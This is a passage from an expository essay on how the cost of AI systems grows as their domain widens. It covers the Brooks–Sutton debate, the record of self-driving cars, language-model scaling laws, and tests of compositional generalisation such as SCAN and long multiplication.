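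The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson* that the human work had only moved to other parts of building a system. Image-recognition networks succeed partly because their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also choose the network, assemble and label the training images, and decide how to train. Brooks mentioned a network for automated driving that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would know that American stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. He argued that engineers who create a huge set of labelled images to teach the network this are still building in knowledge. He wanted to count everything a system needs, including its electricity. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses about 20.

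AlphaZero partly supports Brooks, since people designed its network to match the grid of a board. But DeepMind reused that design, and nearly all the settings, in three games. Brooks counts all the human work a system requires, whereas the argument from combinatorial growth depends on how much work each additional domain adds. In board games, that added work fell from decades of collecting chess knowledge to little more than encoding the rules.

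Sutton's claim is harder to extend beyond games. In self-play, more computation produces more experience because a computer can play a legal game in seconds and always determine who won. Nobody has an equally exact simulator of a hospital ward or a primary school, so more computation does not by itself produce more experience there.

### Skill that builders can buy

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought skill at a game was the wrong thing to measure. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure must account for the system's priors (what it knew before it started), its experience, and how much the tasks differ from those it has already met.

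Chollet argues that builders can give a system skill through unlimited priors, by putting in the answers, or through unlimited experience, by training it on nearly every case it will meet. Deep Blue's builders relied mostly on priors and AlphaZero's mostly on experience. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same chess rating, one after 44 million games and the other after 50,000. By Chollet's definition the second is far more intelligent, and it is a better candidate for learning something new.

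This is a better argument than the combinatorial one against inferring generality from narrow success, because it does not depend on combinatorial growth. It supports step 4 of the argument from combinatorial growth, that success in a small domain does not carry over to a wide one, even if premise 3 is false. It does not support step 5, because an inefficient learner might still learn to do nearly everything people do if its builders could supply enough practice, and the definition sets no limit on practice.

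Not everyone accepts the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a philosophical dialogue, treats efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we intuitively mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may only measure aptitude for one class of puzzle, the abstract puzzles in his ARC tests. A program's priors are also hard to compare with a person's, because a person has years of experience of the world before playing a first game of chess.

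Chollet has kept his definition, but in 2025 he said he had shortened his forecast for general machine intelligence from about ten years to about five. His reason was that newer models had begun to adapt to unfamiliar tasks, which he thought earlier models could not do.

### From Navlab to driverless taxis

A road is much less controlled than a game board, and it isn't reserved for the machine as McCarthy's runway is. Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network called ALVINN to steer, using a few minutes of a person's driving as examples. The network could handle the kind of road it had been trained on, so he trained separate networks for different kinds.

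In July 1995 Pomerleau and Todd Jochem travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in Navlab 5, a minivan with a newer steering program called RALPH. The program tried several possible curves for the road ahead. For each one, it shifted the rows of the camera image to undo the curve, and it chose the curve that made lane markings and other features line up best. It could use any visible feature that ran along the road, even tyre marks or oil stains, so it didn't need a new network for every surface. RALPH steered for 98.2 percent of the 2,849 miles. The two men operated the pedals, and they steered for the remaining 51 miles or so.

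In 2015, many people expected fully self-driving cars soon. In a talk that year, Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said that his eleven-year-old son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he didn't need one. In December, Elon Musk predicted full autonomy in about two years. In Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks recalls that many estimates had driverless cars arriving in 2018, 2019 or 2020.

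Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, but only in a part of the Phoenix area with wide suburban streets and good weather. According to the company's announcements, it did not open the service to everyone in San Francisco until June 2024, 44 months later. Los Angeles followed in November 2024, Austin in March 2025 and Atlanta in June 2025. Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando got their first public riders in January and February 2026, which brought the total to ten metropolitan areas.

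Preparing for a new city also seems to take less time than it did. In San Francisco, Waymo's employees began riding without a driver in March 2022, but the company could not charge the public for such rides until August 2023, 17 months later. In Miami, its cars began driving empty in November 2025, and the first public riders got in about two months later.

These dates are evidence against the idea that each new city is harder than the last, but they exaggerate the improvement. California requires several permits before a company can sell driverless rides, whereas Florida does not, so part of the 17 months was legal delay. Waymo also prepared several cities at once, with far more money and cars than it had in 2020. Its labour per city may therefore have fallen less than the time, but it has not published the hours of work that each city took. None of the ten areas gets regular heavy snow.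 They were a sensible place to start, like the first computers that XCON configured, but they may make widening the domain look easier than it is.

Waymo did not offer the public driverless rides on freeways until November 2025, although Navlab had steered along them thirty years earlier. The difficulty comes mainly from a few bad miles. Most freeway miles are easy, but a car that meets something strange at 65 mph has little time to react and can't safely stop in the lane.

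### Rare events

Widening the domain of a driving program mostly means handling more kinds of rare events. A program that can handle ordinary traffic will eventually encounter a mattress on the road, a horse, or a police officer whose gestures contradict the traffic light.

Progress can be slow even without exponential growth. Suppose the most common kind of surprise happens once every 10,000 miles, the second most common a quarter as often, the third a ninth as often, and so on. In its first million miles, a fleet will have encountered roughly the ten most common kinds. If engineers fix all ten, the remaining kinds together occur about once every 100,000 miles. After 100 million miles, the fleet will have encountered about a hundred kinds, and if engineers fix those too, the rest occur about once every million miles. A hundred times as much driving has made surprises ten times rarer. This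 relationship is a power law, which could be gentler or steeper if the surprises had different frequencies.

Combinations of rare conditions are more worrying, because no fleet will encounter every pair. But a fleet doesn't need to encounter a pair if the right response to it follows from the responses to its parts. A car that slows down for fog and gives cyclists more room can do both when it meets a cyclist in fog.

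Responses that work in separate situations sometimes fail when those situations occur together. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is usually the correct response to a collision, but she was underneath and the car dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because regulators said the company had withheld information. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

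Waymo had a less serious failure of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Its cars treated a dark light as a four-way stop, and by the company's account they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars first sent a request for confirmation to remote staff. This procedure worked when one junction was dark, but with hundreds dark at once, there were so many requests that the answers were slow, and cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion.

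Known problems can also persist. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had passed school buses stopped to let children on or off. Austin's school district said violations had continued after an earlier fix. School buses are common on American roads, so a shortage of examples is not a convincing explanation for the violations.

Waymo's safety record in the cities where it operates is good overall. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared its crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. They found about 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The study appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, but the company has to report its crashes to the federal safety regulator, so outsiders can check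 the crash counts.

Deaths are too rare for that mileage to reveal much about the death rate. American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so human drivers would probably have had fewer than one over the same distance. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a fleet's death rate per mile were p, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be about e<sup>−pn</sup>. Setting this chance to 0.05 and p to the human rate gives n = 3/p, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

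By this measure, one perfect trip is almost no evidence. At the end of 2025 a Tesla owner, David Moss, reported that his car had driven about 2,700 miles from Los Angeles to South Carolina under his supervision, without him ever having to take over. He had completed what Navlab's engineers started in 1995, but reaching RAND's figure would take about 100,000 such trips.

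## Language models: how cost grows with breadth, 2019 to 2026

DeepMind trained a separate network for each board game, and Waymo has expanded its service city by city, but language model developers cover law, chemistry, cookery and small talk with a single network. They split an enormous amount of text into tokens and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the network's parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. A network predicts a chemistry textbook better if it has stored some chemistry, so the same procedure builds up knowledge of whatever the text is about.

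Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, said in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations that, given more computation and data, relatively simple algorithms "get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks across the board". If he is right, nobody has to write a new program for each domain, and the growth that the critics predicted would have to appear in the number of parameters, the amount of data or the cost of computing.

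### Counting the parameters

Andrej Karpathy's public program nanoGPT defines and trains the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 in about 600 lines of code, though it relies on a large library of standard routines. Adding a subject to the training text requires no change to the code. But the code can't answer questions without the model's parameters, which make up nearly all of the complete program's length.

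The table assumes 16 bits per parameter. The counts for GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022). The last two come from Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) and *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

| Model | Year | Parameters | Used for each token | Storage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | all | 3 GB |
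| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | all | 350 GB |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | all | 560 GB |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | all | 140 GB |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 1.35 TB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 2.1 TB |

Program length grew 700-fold from the first model to the last. The models also improved in many other ways, so the table does not show how much of that growth went toward breadth. Chinchilla is shorter than GPT-3 but does better on most tests.

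In principle, one could also write the program as the training code plus the training text, from which a computer could recreate the parameters. That version would be longer, since the collection of text behind Chinchilla takes up about 10.5 TB, 75 times as much as its parameters. By Brooks's way of counting, the human labour in such a model includes the work of everyone who wrote the text.

The two Mistral models are mixtures of experts. Each contains many smaller networks, and a routing step picks a few of them for every token, so Mistral Large 4 uses only about 5 percent of its parameters at a time. Lighthill worried that a program must search through more and more groupings of facts as its knowledge base grows. A network produces each token without such a search. It performs roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter in use, or about 100 billion operations per token for Mistral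 Large 4, whether the question involves one subject or five. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning does more computation because it produces more tokens. Mistral Large 4 has 56 percent more parameters than the older model but does only about 27 percent more computation per token. Mistral AI charges $2.10 per million tokens of its output.

### A law for prediction error

Running a very long program is therefore affordable, and the dispute is mostly about the cost of training it. Researchers measure the result of training by the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A network that always gave the correct token a probability of 37 percent would have a loss of about 1. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0.

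In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, including Amodei, found that the loss falls as a power law when builders add parameters, data or computation. They recommended spending most of any extra computation on bigger networks. With ten times the computation, a builder should use 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, checked this advice by training over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They summarised the results in a formula for the loss L of a network with N parameters after D tokens of training:

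L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. More parameters and more text can reduce only these two terms. The original estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a network with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the three terms are 1.69, 0.083 and 0.163, which add up to about 1.94.

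They also concluded that builders should increase parameters and text in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as their earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, ranging from high-school geography to professional law. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in 51 of them, the same in two, and lower in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Many of Gopher's parameters were evidently unnecessary.

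Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected the formula. They recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the formula fit them poorly. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20 for Chinchilla. These problems arose partly because DeepMind's paper gave rounded exponents. DeepMind's fitting procedure had also stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The new estimates, E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, imply about 20 tokens per parameter.

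*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio hardly changes with the budget because the two exponents are nearly equal. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Many companies instead train a smaller model on far more text because it costs less to run.

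### What it costs to halve the error

The last two terms of the formula make up the reducible loss. Halving A/N<sup>α</sup> requires doubling N<sup>α</sup>, which means multiplying N by 2<sup>1/α</sup>. With the original exponents, halving both terms takes about 7.7 times the parameters and 11.9 times the text. Training requires roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the computation rises about 91-fold. With the corrected exponents, the factors are 7.3 for parameters, 6.7 for text and 49 for computation.

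The next table applies the corrected formula to three successive halvings, starting from Chinchilla.

| Halvings | Parameters | Tokens | Training operations | Reducible loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.157 |
| 1 | 514 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.078 |
| 2 | 3.8 trillion | 62 trillion | 1.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 0.039 |
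| 3 | 28 trillion | 412 trillion | 6.8 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 0.020 |

The largest model used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters, so the last rows are a long extrapolation. The growth is still a power law, but a steep one, with computation rising as about the 5.6th power of the factor by which the reducible loss falls.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, considers such growth a sign of failure. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points to a graph from OpenAI's 2020 paper in which cutting the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times the computation. If accuracy is the reciprocal of the loss, the computation grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists usually consider polynomial growth manageable, but they rarely encounter powers above 3. Ord finds that computation grows exponentially for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, because each equal step in its score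 on a mathematics contest required multiplying the computation. He compares this to brute force, where a program tries every solution.

Ord's factor of a million is much larger than 49 because he halves the whole loss, including the part that no predictor could remove. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) applies the same approach to a chart by Hoffmann and colleagues and gets an exponent of 0.048, close to Ord's 0.050. But under the corrected formula, Chinchilla has a loss of 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible, so no amount of computation could halve the total. The total loss is therefore a poor measure of how much remains to be done. Ord also notes that the line on the DeepMind chart bends, so the computation required rises even faster than a power law. An irreducible loss would produce such a bend.

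### Why both sides accept the curve

The people who run the leading companies accept that costs rise steeply. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, gives an example in which a $1 million model solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. In both descriptions, linear progress requires exponentially growing resources, as Ord complains.

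Amodei and Altman call this steady progress because they expect each step to be worth far more than the last. Amodei suggests that another factor of ten may separate an undergraduate's skill from a PhD's. Altman claims, without offering measurements, that the value of linearly increasing intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so he sees no reason for investment to stop growing soon. Ord accepts that this claim could be true, and that a rich company might reach extremely valuable abilities before running out of money.

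Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to reach any given level. Ord cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training computation has grown fourfold a year while algorithms have cut the computation needed to about a third each year. Together these amount to a twelvefold annual increase in effective computation, enough to achieve the 49-fold increase that one halving requires in about 19 months. Progress therefore looks regular over time, but it depends on a fourfold annual increase in training computation, which would reach a factor of a million in ten years. No industry could keep that up for long.

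Ord objects that better algorithms reduce only the constant factor and don't change how fast cost grows with accuracy. That matters if accuracy has to keep rising forever, but general machine intelligence requires only some fixed level, even if nobody knows what it is. If a sufficient model would cost 49 times as much to train as today's, and algorithms kept cutting the cost to a third each year, its cost would fall to that of today's model in about three and a half years.

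These figures show the resources needed to predict one mixture of text more accurately, not those needed to add a domain. In a related objection, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, while users care about new abilities, and no law predicts when those will appear. Researchers have to vary breadth directly to find out how it affects the resources needed.

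### Adding languages

Languages are a convenient measure of breadth because they are countable. For *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on text in more than 400 languages and tested them on 48.

Adding languages to a model of fixed size usually makes it worse at each one, an effect researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues calculated that to prevent this when the number of languages doubles, the model needs about 1.18 times the parameters and 1.66 times the total training text. That means nearly twice the computation. Going from 50 languages to 400, which is three doublings, requires about 1.6 times the parameters, 4.6 times the text and 7.5 times the computation, while the number of language pairs rises 65-fold, from 1,225 to 79,800.

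The required computation thus grows roughly in proportion to the number of languages, while program length grows much more slowly. When the number of languages doubles, the model needs 17 percent less text in each language, because it learns some of what it needs from the others.

Languages can also interfere with one another. In a separate experiment with 2-billion-parameter models, Longpre and colleagues split the training text equally between two languages. If the second language neither helped nor hurt, a model would need twice as much text in total to do as well in the first. By their scores, which they measured directly for 80 pairs and estimated for the others, models needed on average about 2.23 times as much text for pairs that shared a script and 2.39 times as much for other pairs. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, while Urdu and Pashto did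 badly with every partner. The rule for doubling the number of languages also enlarges the network, and the added capacity reduces some of this interference.

Adding languages is probably an easy way to broaden a model. French and Spanish texts describe the same world, so a model that learns Spanish after French can reuse most of its knowledge. Chemistry and contract law have less in common. The experiments also measured only loss, in models far smaller than the leading ones. Many languages don't have enough text to train a model by the rule. In Hindi and Swahili, the gains shrank as training repeated the same text.

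### Adding facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a network can hold. They invented people so that they would know exactly how much information the text contained. Each person has a birth date (67,200 possibilities), a birth city (200), a university (300), a field of study (100) and an employer (263). The date takes log<sub>2</sub> 67,200, or about 16 bits, and all five facts together take about 47. They turned these facts into short biographies with varied wording, for up to 20 million people, and trained networks of many sizes on them.

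The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of their size and design, when the training text presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, each new person takes up about 23 parameters, plus a few for the name, so 20 million people need roughly half a billion. The knowledge base grows linearly, as Minsky assumed. His million facts, at Papert's 1,000 bits each, would fill half a billion parameters, a third of the number in GPT-2. Cyc's 30 million assertions would fill 15 billion at the same rate.

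A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts stored only about a quarter less knowledge than an ordinary network of the same size, although it used less than a tenth of its parameters at a time. This supports the idea that a program can hold much more knowledge without needing proportionally more computation for each answer.

The invented biographies leave out two difficulties. First, most text on the web contains little worth learning. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk for every useful one, and presented each useful fact 100 times, the networks stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge. Starting the useful passages with a consistent label, much like the name of a reliable website, raised this to half. Second, much of common sense consists of what one fact implies about others. The invented facts are independent, so knowing where someone studied implies nothing else.

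How much a broad system must store is still uncertain. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a newer measurement of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would mean that networks can store even more per parameter. But it also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters, roughly the number in Mistral Large 4, and 100 passes through the data. The two parameter estimates differ more than 100-fold, partly because they cover different collections of knowledge. In both accounts, capacity grows linearly with the number of parameters.

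### Rare concepts

A controlled experiment can present each fact 1,000 times, but on the web some facts appear more often than others. Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues, in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), studied 34 models that connect images with text. They counted how often about 4,000 concepts appeared in five collections of training data and compared the counts with the models' performance on those concepts. Each equal gain in performance on a concept required multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. For instance, if going from 100 pictures of a bird species to 1,000 adds ten percentage points, the next ten points require 10,000 pictures in total, and the ten after that require 100,000.

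The amount of data needed grows exponentially with accuracy on one concept, but in proportion to the number of concepts. If 10,000 pictures are enough for each concept, a thousand more concepts need ten million more pictures, and a million more need ten billion.

Rare concepts make the problem worse for builders who gather data indiscriminately. To find 10,000 pictures of something that appears in one picture out of ten million, they have to collect 100 billion pictures. Developers of driverless cars have the same difficulty with rare events on the road. Builders can search for rare concepts deliberately, but that requires some of the human labour that learning was supposed to save.

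The study mostly compares concepts that already differed in frequency, so the common ones might also be easier to recognise for other reasons. Udandarao and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for the similarity of training and test images and by repeating the analysis on synthetic data, and the trend remained.

Combinations may be rare even when their parts are common. In 2025 Helen Qu and Sang Michael Xie tested CLIP, an image-and-text model, on synthetic pictures containing pairs of objects. Accuracy was about 14 percentage points lower for the pairs that appeared together least often in the training text, given how common each object was, than for the pairs that appeared together most often. This study addresses the critics' argument more directly than the others because it tests combinations of objects. But CLIP still recognised many objects in unusual pairs, and the drop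 would have been far larger if it had needed to learn each pair from scratch.

### Groups of skills that never occurred together

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) tries to explain how a network could combine skills in ways that were absent from its training data. A set of 1,000 basic skills, such as using a metaphor or drawing an inference from a general rule, contains over 8 trillion groups of five. That is nearly six times the number of tokens in Chinchilla's training data, so most of these groups could not have appeared there.

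Arora and Goyal start from the fact that scaling laws hold for new text. New passages need skills in new combinations, and a network that failed on all of these could not keep its loss low. They assume that each passage requires a few randomly chosen skills. Suppose a network fails on 4 percent of passages. For two passages chosen at random, the chance that it fails on at least one is at most 8 percent. For a larger network that fails on 2 percent of passages, that chance is at most 4 percent. The larger network therefore handles two passages, with all the skills they require, at least as reliably as the smaller one handles one. To do the same with four passages, the failure rate on single passages has to fall to a quarter of the smaller network's, or 1 percent.

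If failures decline in step with the reducible loss, doubling the size of a group of skills requires halving that loss, which takes about 49 times the computation under the corrected formula. The computation required would therefore follow a steep power law in group size, but grow far more slowly than the number of possible groups. Going from pairs of skills to groups of four would take about 49 times the computation, while the number of possible groups rises about 83,000-fold, from 499,500 to 41 billion.

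The weakest assumption is that skills occur together at random. In real text, metaphors appear in poems more often than in tax returns. CLIP's lower accuracy on unusual pairs suggests that a network can have a low average loss and still fail on combinations that writers rarely use. Different assumptions also lead to different predictions. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) assumes that networks build advanced skills out of concepts and simpler skills, and can combine a set of skills only when a chain of connections links every pair. It predicts that the ability to combine them appears abruptly once the network is large enough.

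Arora, Goyal and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 with an exam called Skill-Mix. A program picks a few skills at random from a list of 101, along with one of 100 topics, and prompts a language model to write a short text on that topic that shows every skill. In one example, the topic was sewing and the skills were metaphor, spatial reasoning and self-serving bias. GPT-4 wrote in the voice of a needle that finds its way through a maze and blames any mistakes on cheap thread. With five skills and one topic, there are nearly 8 billion possible requests.

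Most models in the first tests managed only two or three skills at a time, but GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. In 2024 some of the same researchers gave smaller models extra training on good texts that combined two or three skills. The models then improved at combining four or five, even with kinds of skills that the extra training had left out. This is good evidence that networks can learn something general about combining skills. The evidence is limited because language models graded the texts, and because writing three sentences does not require a model to keep a long chain of steps free of errors.

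### Compute, text and breadth since 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that many people found it disappointing and that it strengthened doubts about further scaling. The scaling law predicts a modest improvement. Ten times the computation reduces the reducible loss by about a third, which at GPT-4's scale would lower the total loss by only about 1.4 percent. The disappointment is better evidence of how much computation each improvement takes than of an end to progress.

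Forecasts based on computation alone have also been too low. Georgetown University's research centre CSET describes a projection in which raising a coding model's budget from $10 million to $100 million lifts its pass rate from about 65 percent to 75 percent. In the same projection, a billion-dollar model reaches about 80 percent and a trillion-dollar model only 90 percent. By the time CSET published these figures, the actual records were already higher because people had found better ways to use existing models.

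Developers may run out of text before they run out of money. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models (2025) on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. A second halving from Chinchilla's level would need 62 trillion tokens, which the estimated stock could supply, but a third would need 412 trillion. The stock is not a strict limit, because repeating text a few times helps almost as much as adding new text, and developers can also train models on text generated by other models. But the cheapest source of breadth, text that people have already written for other reasons, can't keep growing at the rate the formula requires.

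Companies have responded by spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the methods that lead to correct answers. Amodei reports large gains from this on mathematics, coding competitions and similar reasoning tasks, where a computer can check the result, as it could in AlphaZero's board games. A program can't check advice to a grieving friend in the same way, so it is less clear how far this training widens a model's abilities.

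Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computation. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's published results that increasing the computation for reinforcement learning 10,000-fold typically yields the same gain as increasing the computation per answer 100-fold. Developers could manage such increases at first because they were using very little computation for reinforcement learning. Ord expects most further gains of this kind to come from letting models produce more reasoning for each answer, which would add computation each time a model is used rather than once during training.

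The models that companies release differ in size, data and training method all at once, so their scores don't show how much breadth came from scale alone. Longpre and colleagues could answer that question for languages because they varied the number of languages and model size separately. A similar experiment with school subjects or professions would be a much better test of the critics' argument, but it would need an agreed way to count the subjects a model has learned.

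## Tests that lengthen or recombine the task, 2018 to 2026

Small artificial tasks are easier to vary than school subjects because a test designer can change one thing at a time. Some researchers combine the same parts of a task in new ways, and others make the problem longer without changing its rules. Both methods rapidly increase the number of possible problems, while the rules for solving them hardly change. A system that has learned the rules should therefore keep working, while one that has mostly stored solutions should fail.

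### A new verb

Someone who learns the verb "to dax" can dax twice, or dax and then sing, without further lessons. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks could not explain this ability. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a small test of it called SCAN. A network reads a command made from a vocabulary of 13 words and writes out the matching actions, using six kinds of action. For example, "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump. The grammar allows 20,910 commands.

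When Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80 percent of the commands, the best one got 99.8 percent of the rest right. Training on 4 percent, or about 840 commands, still gave an accuracy of about 93 percent. This is good compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts.

The networks did much worse when the missing commands followed a pattern. Networks trained on "jump" only on its own, along with thousands of commands that used other verbs, got at most 1.2 percent of the longer "jump" commands right. In the same test with "turn left", the score was 90.3 percent, because the action of turning left also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left". Networks trained on sequences of up to 22 actions got at most 20.8 percent right on commands that require 24 to 48 actions.

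Adding a few examples to the training set greatly reduced the failure with "jump". With 8 longer "jump" commands, a network got 38.3 percent of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4 percent. SCAN contains more than 7,000 such commands. If every new verb takes about 32 examples, the training data grows linearly with the number of verbs, while the number of commands grows roughly with the square of that number, because a command joins at most two verbs. The network needs far more examples than a person does, but the amount of data it needs would not grow combinatorially.

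*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), which Baroni co-wrote, warns that success on SCAN doesn't necessarily require strong generalization. Later successes depended on human help. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google got an existing language model to solve over 99 percent of the longer commands by giving it 14 worked examples of splitting a long command into short ones and translating them in turn. With ordinary step-by-step examples, the same model solved only 16 percent. SCAN had been public for years, so parts of it may have been in the model's training data, but that would have helped with both kinds of example.

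### Larger networks and new combinations

Early evidence on whether scale solves the problem was mixed. In *-CFQ* (2020), networks translated English questions into database queries. They struggled with new combinations at every size of training set, although more data kept helping. Errors rose when the researchers widened the range of language, and more data made up for only part of the rise. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) summarises a study by Linlu Qiu and colleagues that compared language models of different sizes. After extra training on the task, larger models did no better than smaller ones on new combinations, or did worse. When the models worked from examples in the prompt instead, larger ones did better than smaller ones, but smaller models with extra training still beat them.

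Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug reported a more hopeful result in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025). They generated artificial tasks, each built from a few modules on a fixed list, then trained networks on some of the combinations and tested them on others. With enough training tasks and a large enough network, the networks also handled the combinations left out of training.

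They also proved that, for a general class of such tasks, a standard network can get arbitrarily close to the right answers with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules. A list of 100 modules allows about 75 million groups of five, and a list of 200 allows about 2.5 billion. The number of tasks rises 34-fold, but the network needs only about twice as many neurons. The number of parameters may grow faster, because each neuron can connect to many others, but at most roughly with the square of the number of modules.

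The result requires that all the tasks combine their modules in the same general way, that the input let the network identify which modules a task contains, and that the training tasks cover the possibilities well enough. If two modules always occur together, for instance, the network cannot learn what each one does by itself. SCAN's "jump" test breaks the coverage condition, since "jump" never appears in a combination during training. The proof shows that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. The experiments suggest that training often does, at least for artificial tasks.

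For these tasks, the theorem contradicts premise 3 of the argument from combinatorial growth, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the program. A critic can reply that nobody has a list of the world's modules, and that the modules may not combine in one general way. McCarthy made a similar complaint about programs with too few concepts.

### Multiplying longer numbers

Long multiplication uses a short rule to solve an enormous number of problems. Adding a digit to both numbers multiplies the number of possible problems by 100, but the method needs only a few more one-digit products.

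In early 2023, Dziri, Lu and colleagues gave multiplication problems to the leading language models (*Faith and Fate*, 2023). GPT-4 got 59 percent right with three-digit numbers, about 4 percent with four-digit numbers and practically none with five-digit numbers. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million problems of up to four by two digits. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on step-by-step solutions did not fix the failure on larger problems.

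Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match pieces of a problem to pieces they have seen before, without learning the procedure. They found evidence in the steps GPT-3 wrote out for four-by-two-digit multiplication problems, a size missing from that round of training. Of its correct answers, 82.3 percent came with at least one mistake in the steps. If a network had to see every problem, the cost of data would grow very quickly. They estimated that training GPT-3 on all problems of up to five by five digits would cost $12 million, or $700 million with the steps included.

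A network can learn to multiply five-digit numbers from a small fraction of the possible problems. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) worked with GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model. After ordinary training on five-by-five-digit multiplication, it got 2 percent of problems right. They then trained a teacher network to write out the steps, and trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's internal numbers instead of its text. The combined system gave the answer directly and was right 96 percent of the time. It trained on 808,000 problems, about one in ten thousand of those possible. But it was tested only on the length it had practised, so the result does not refute the finding about longer numbers.

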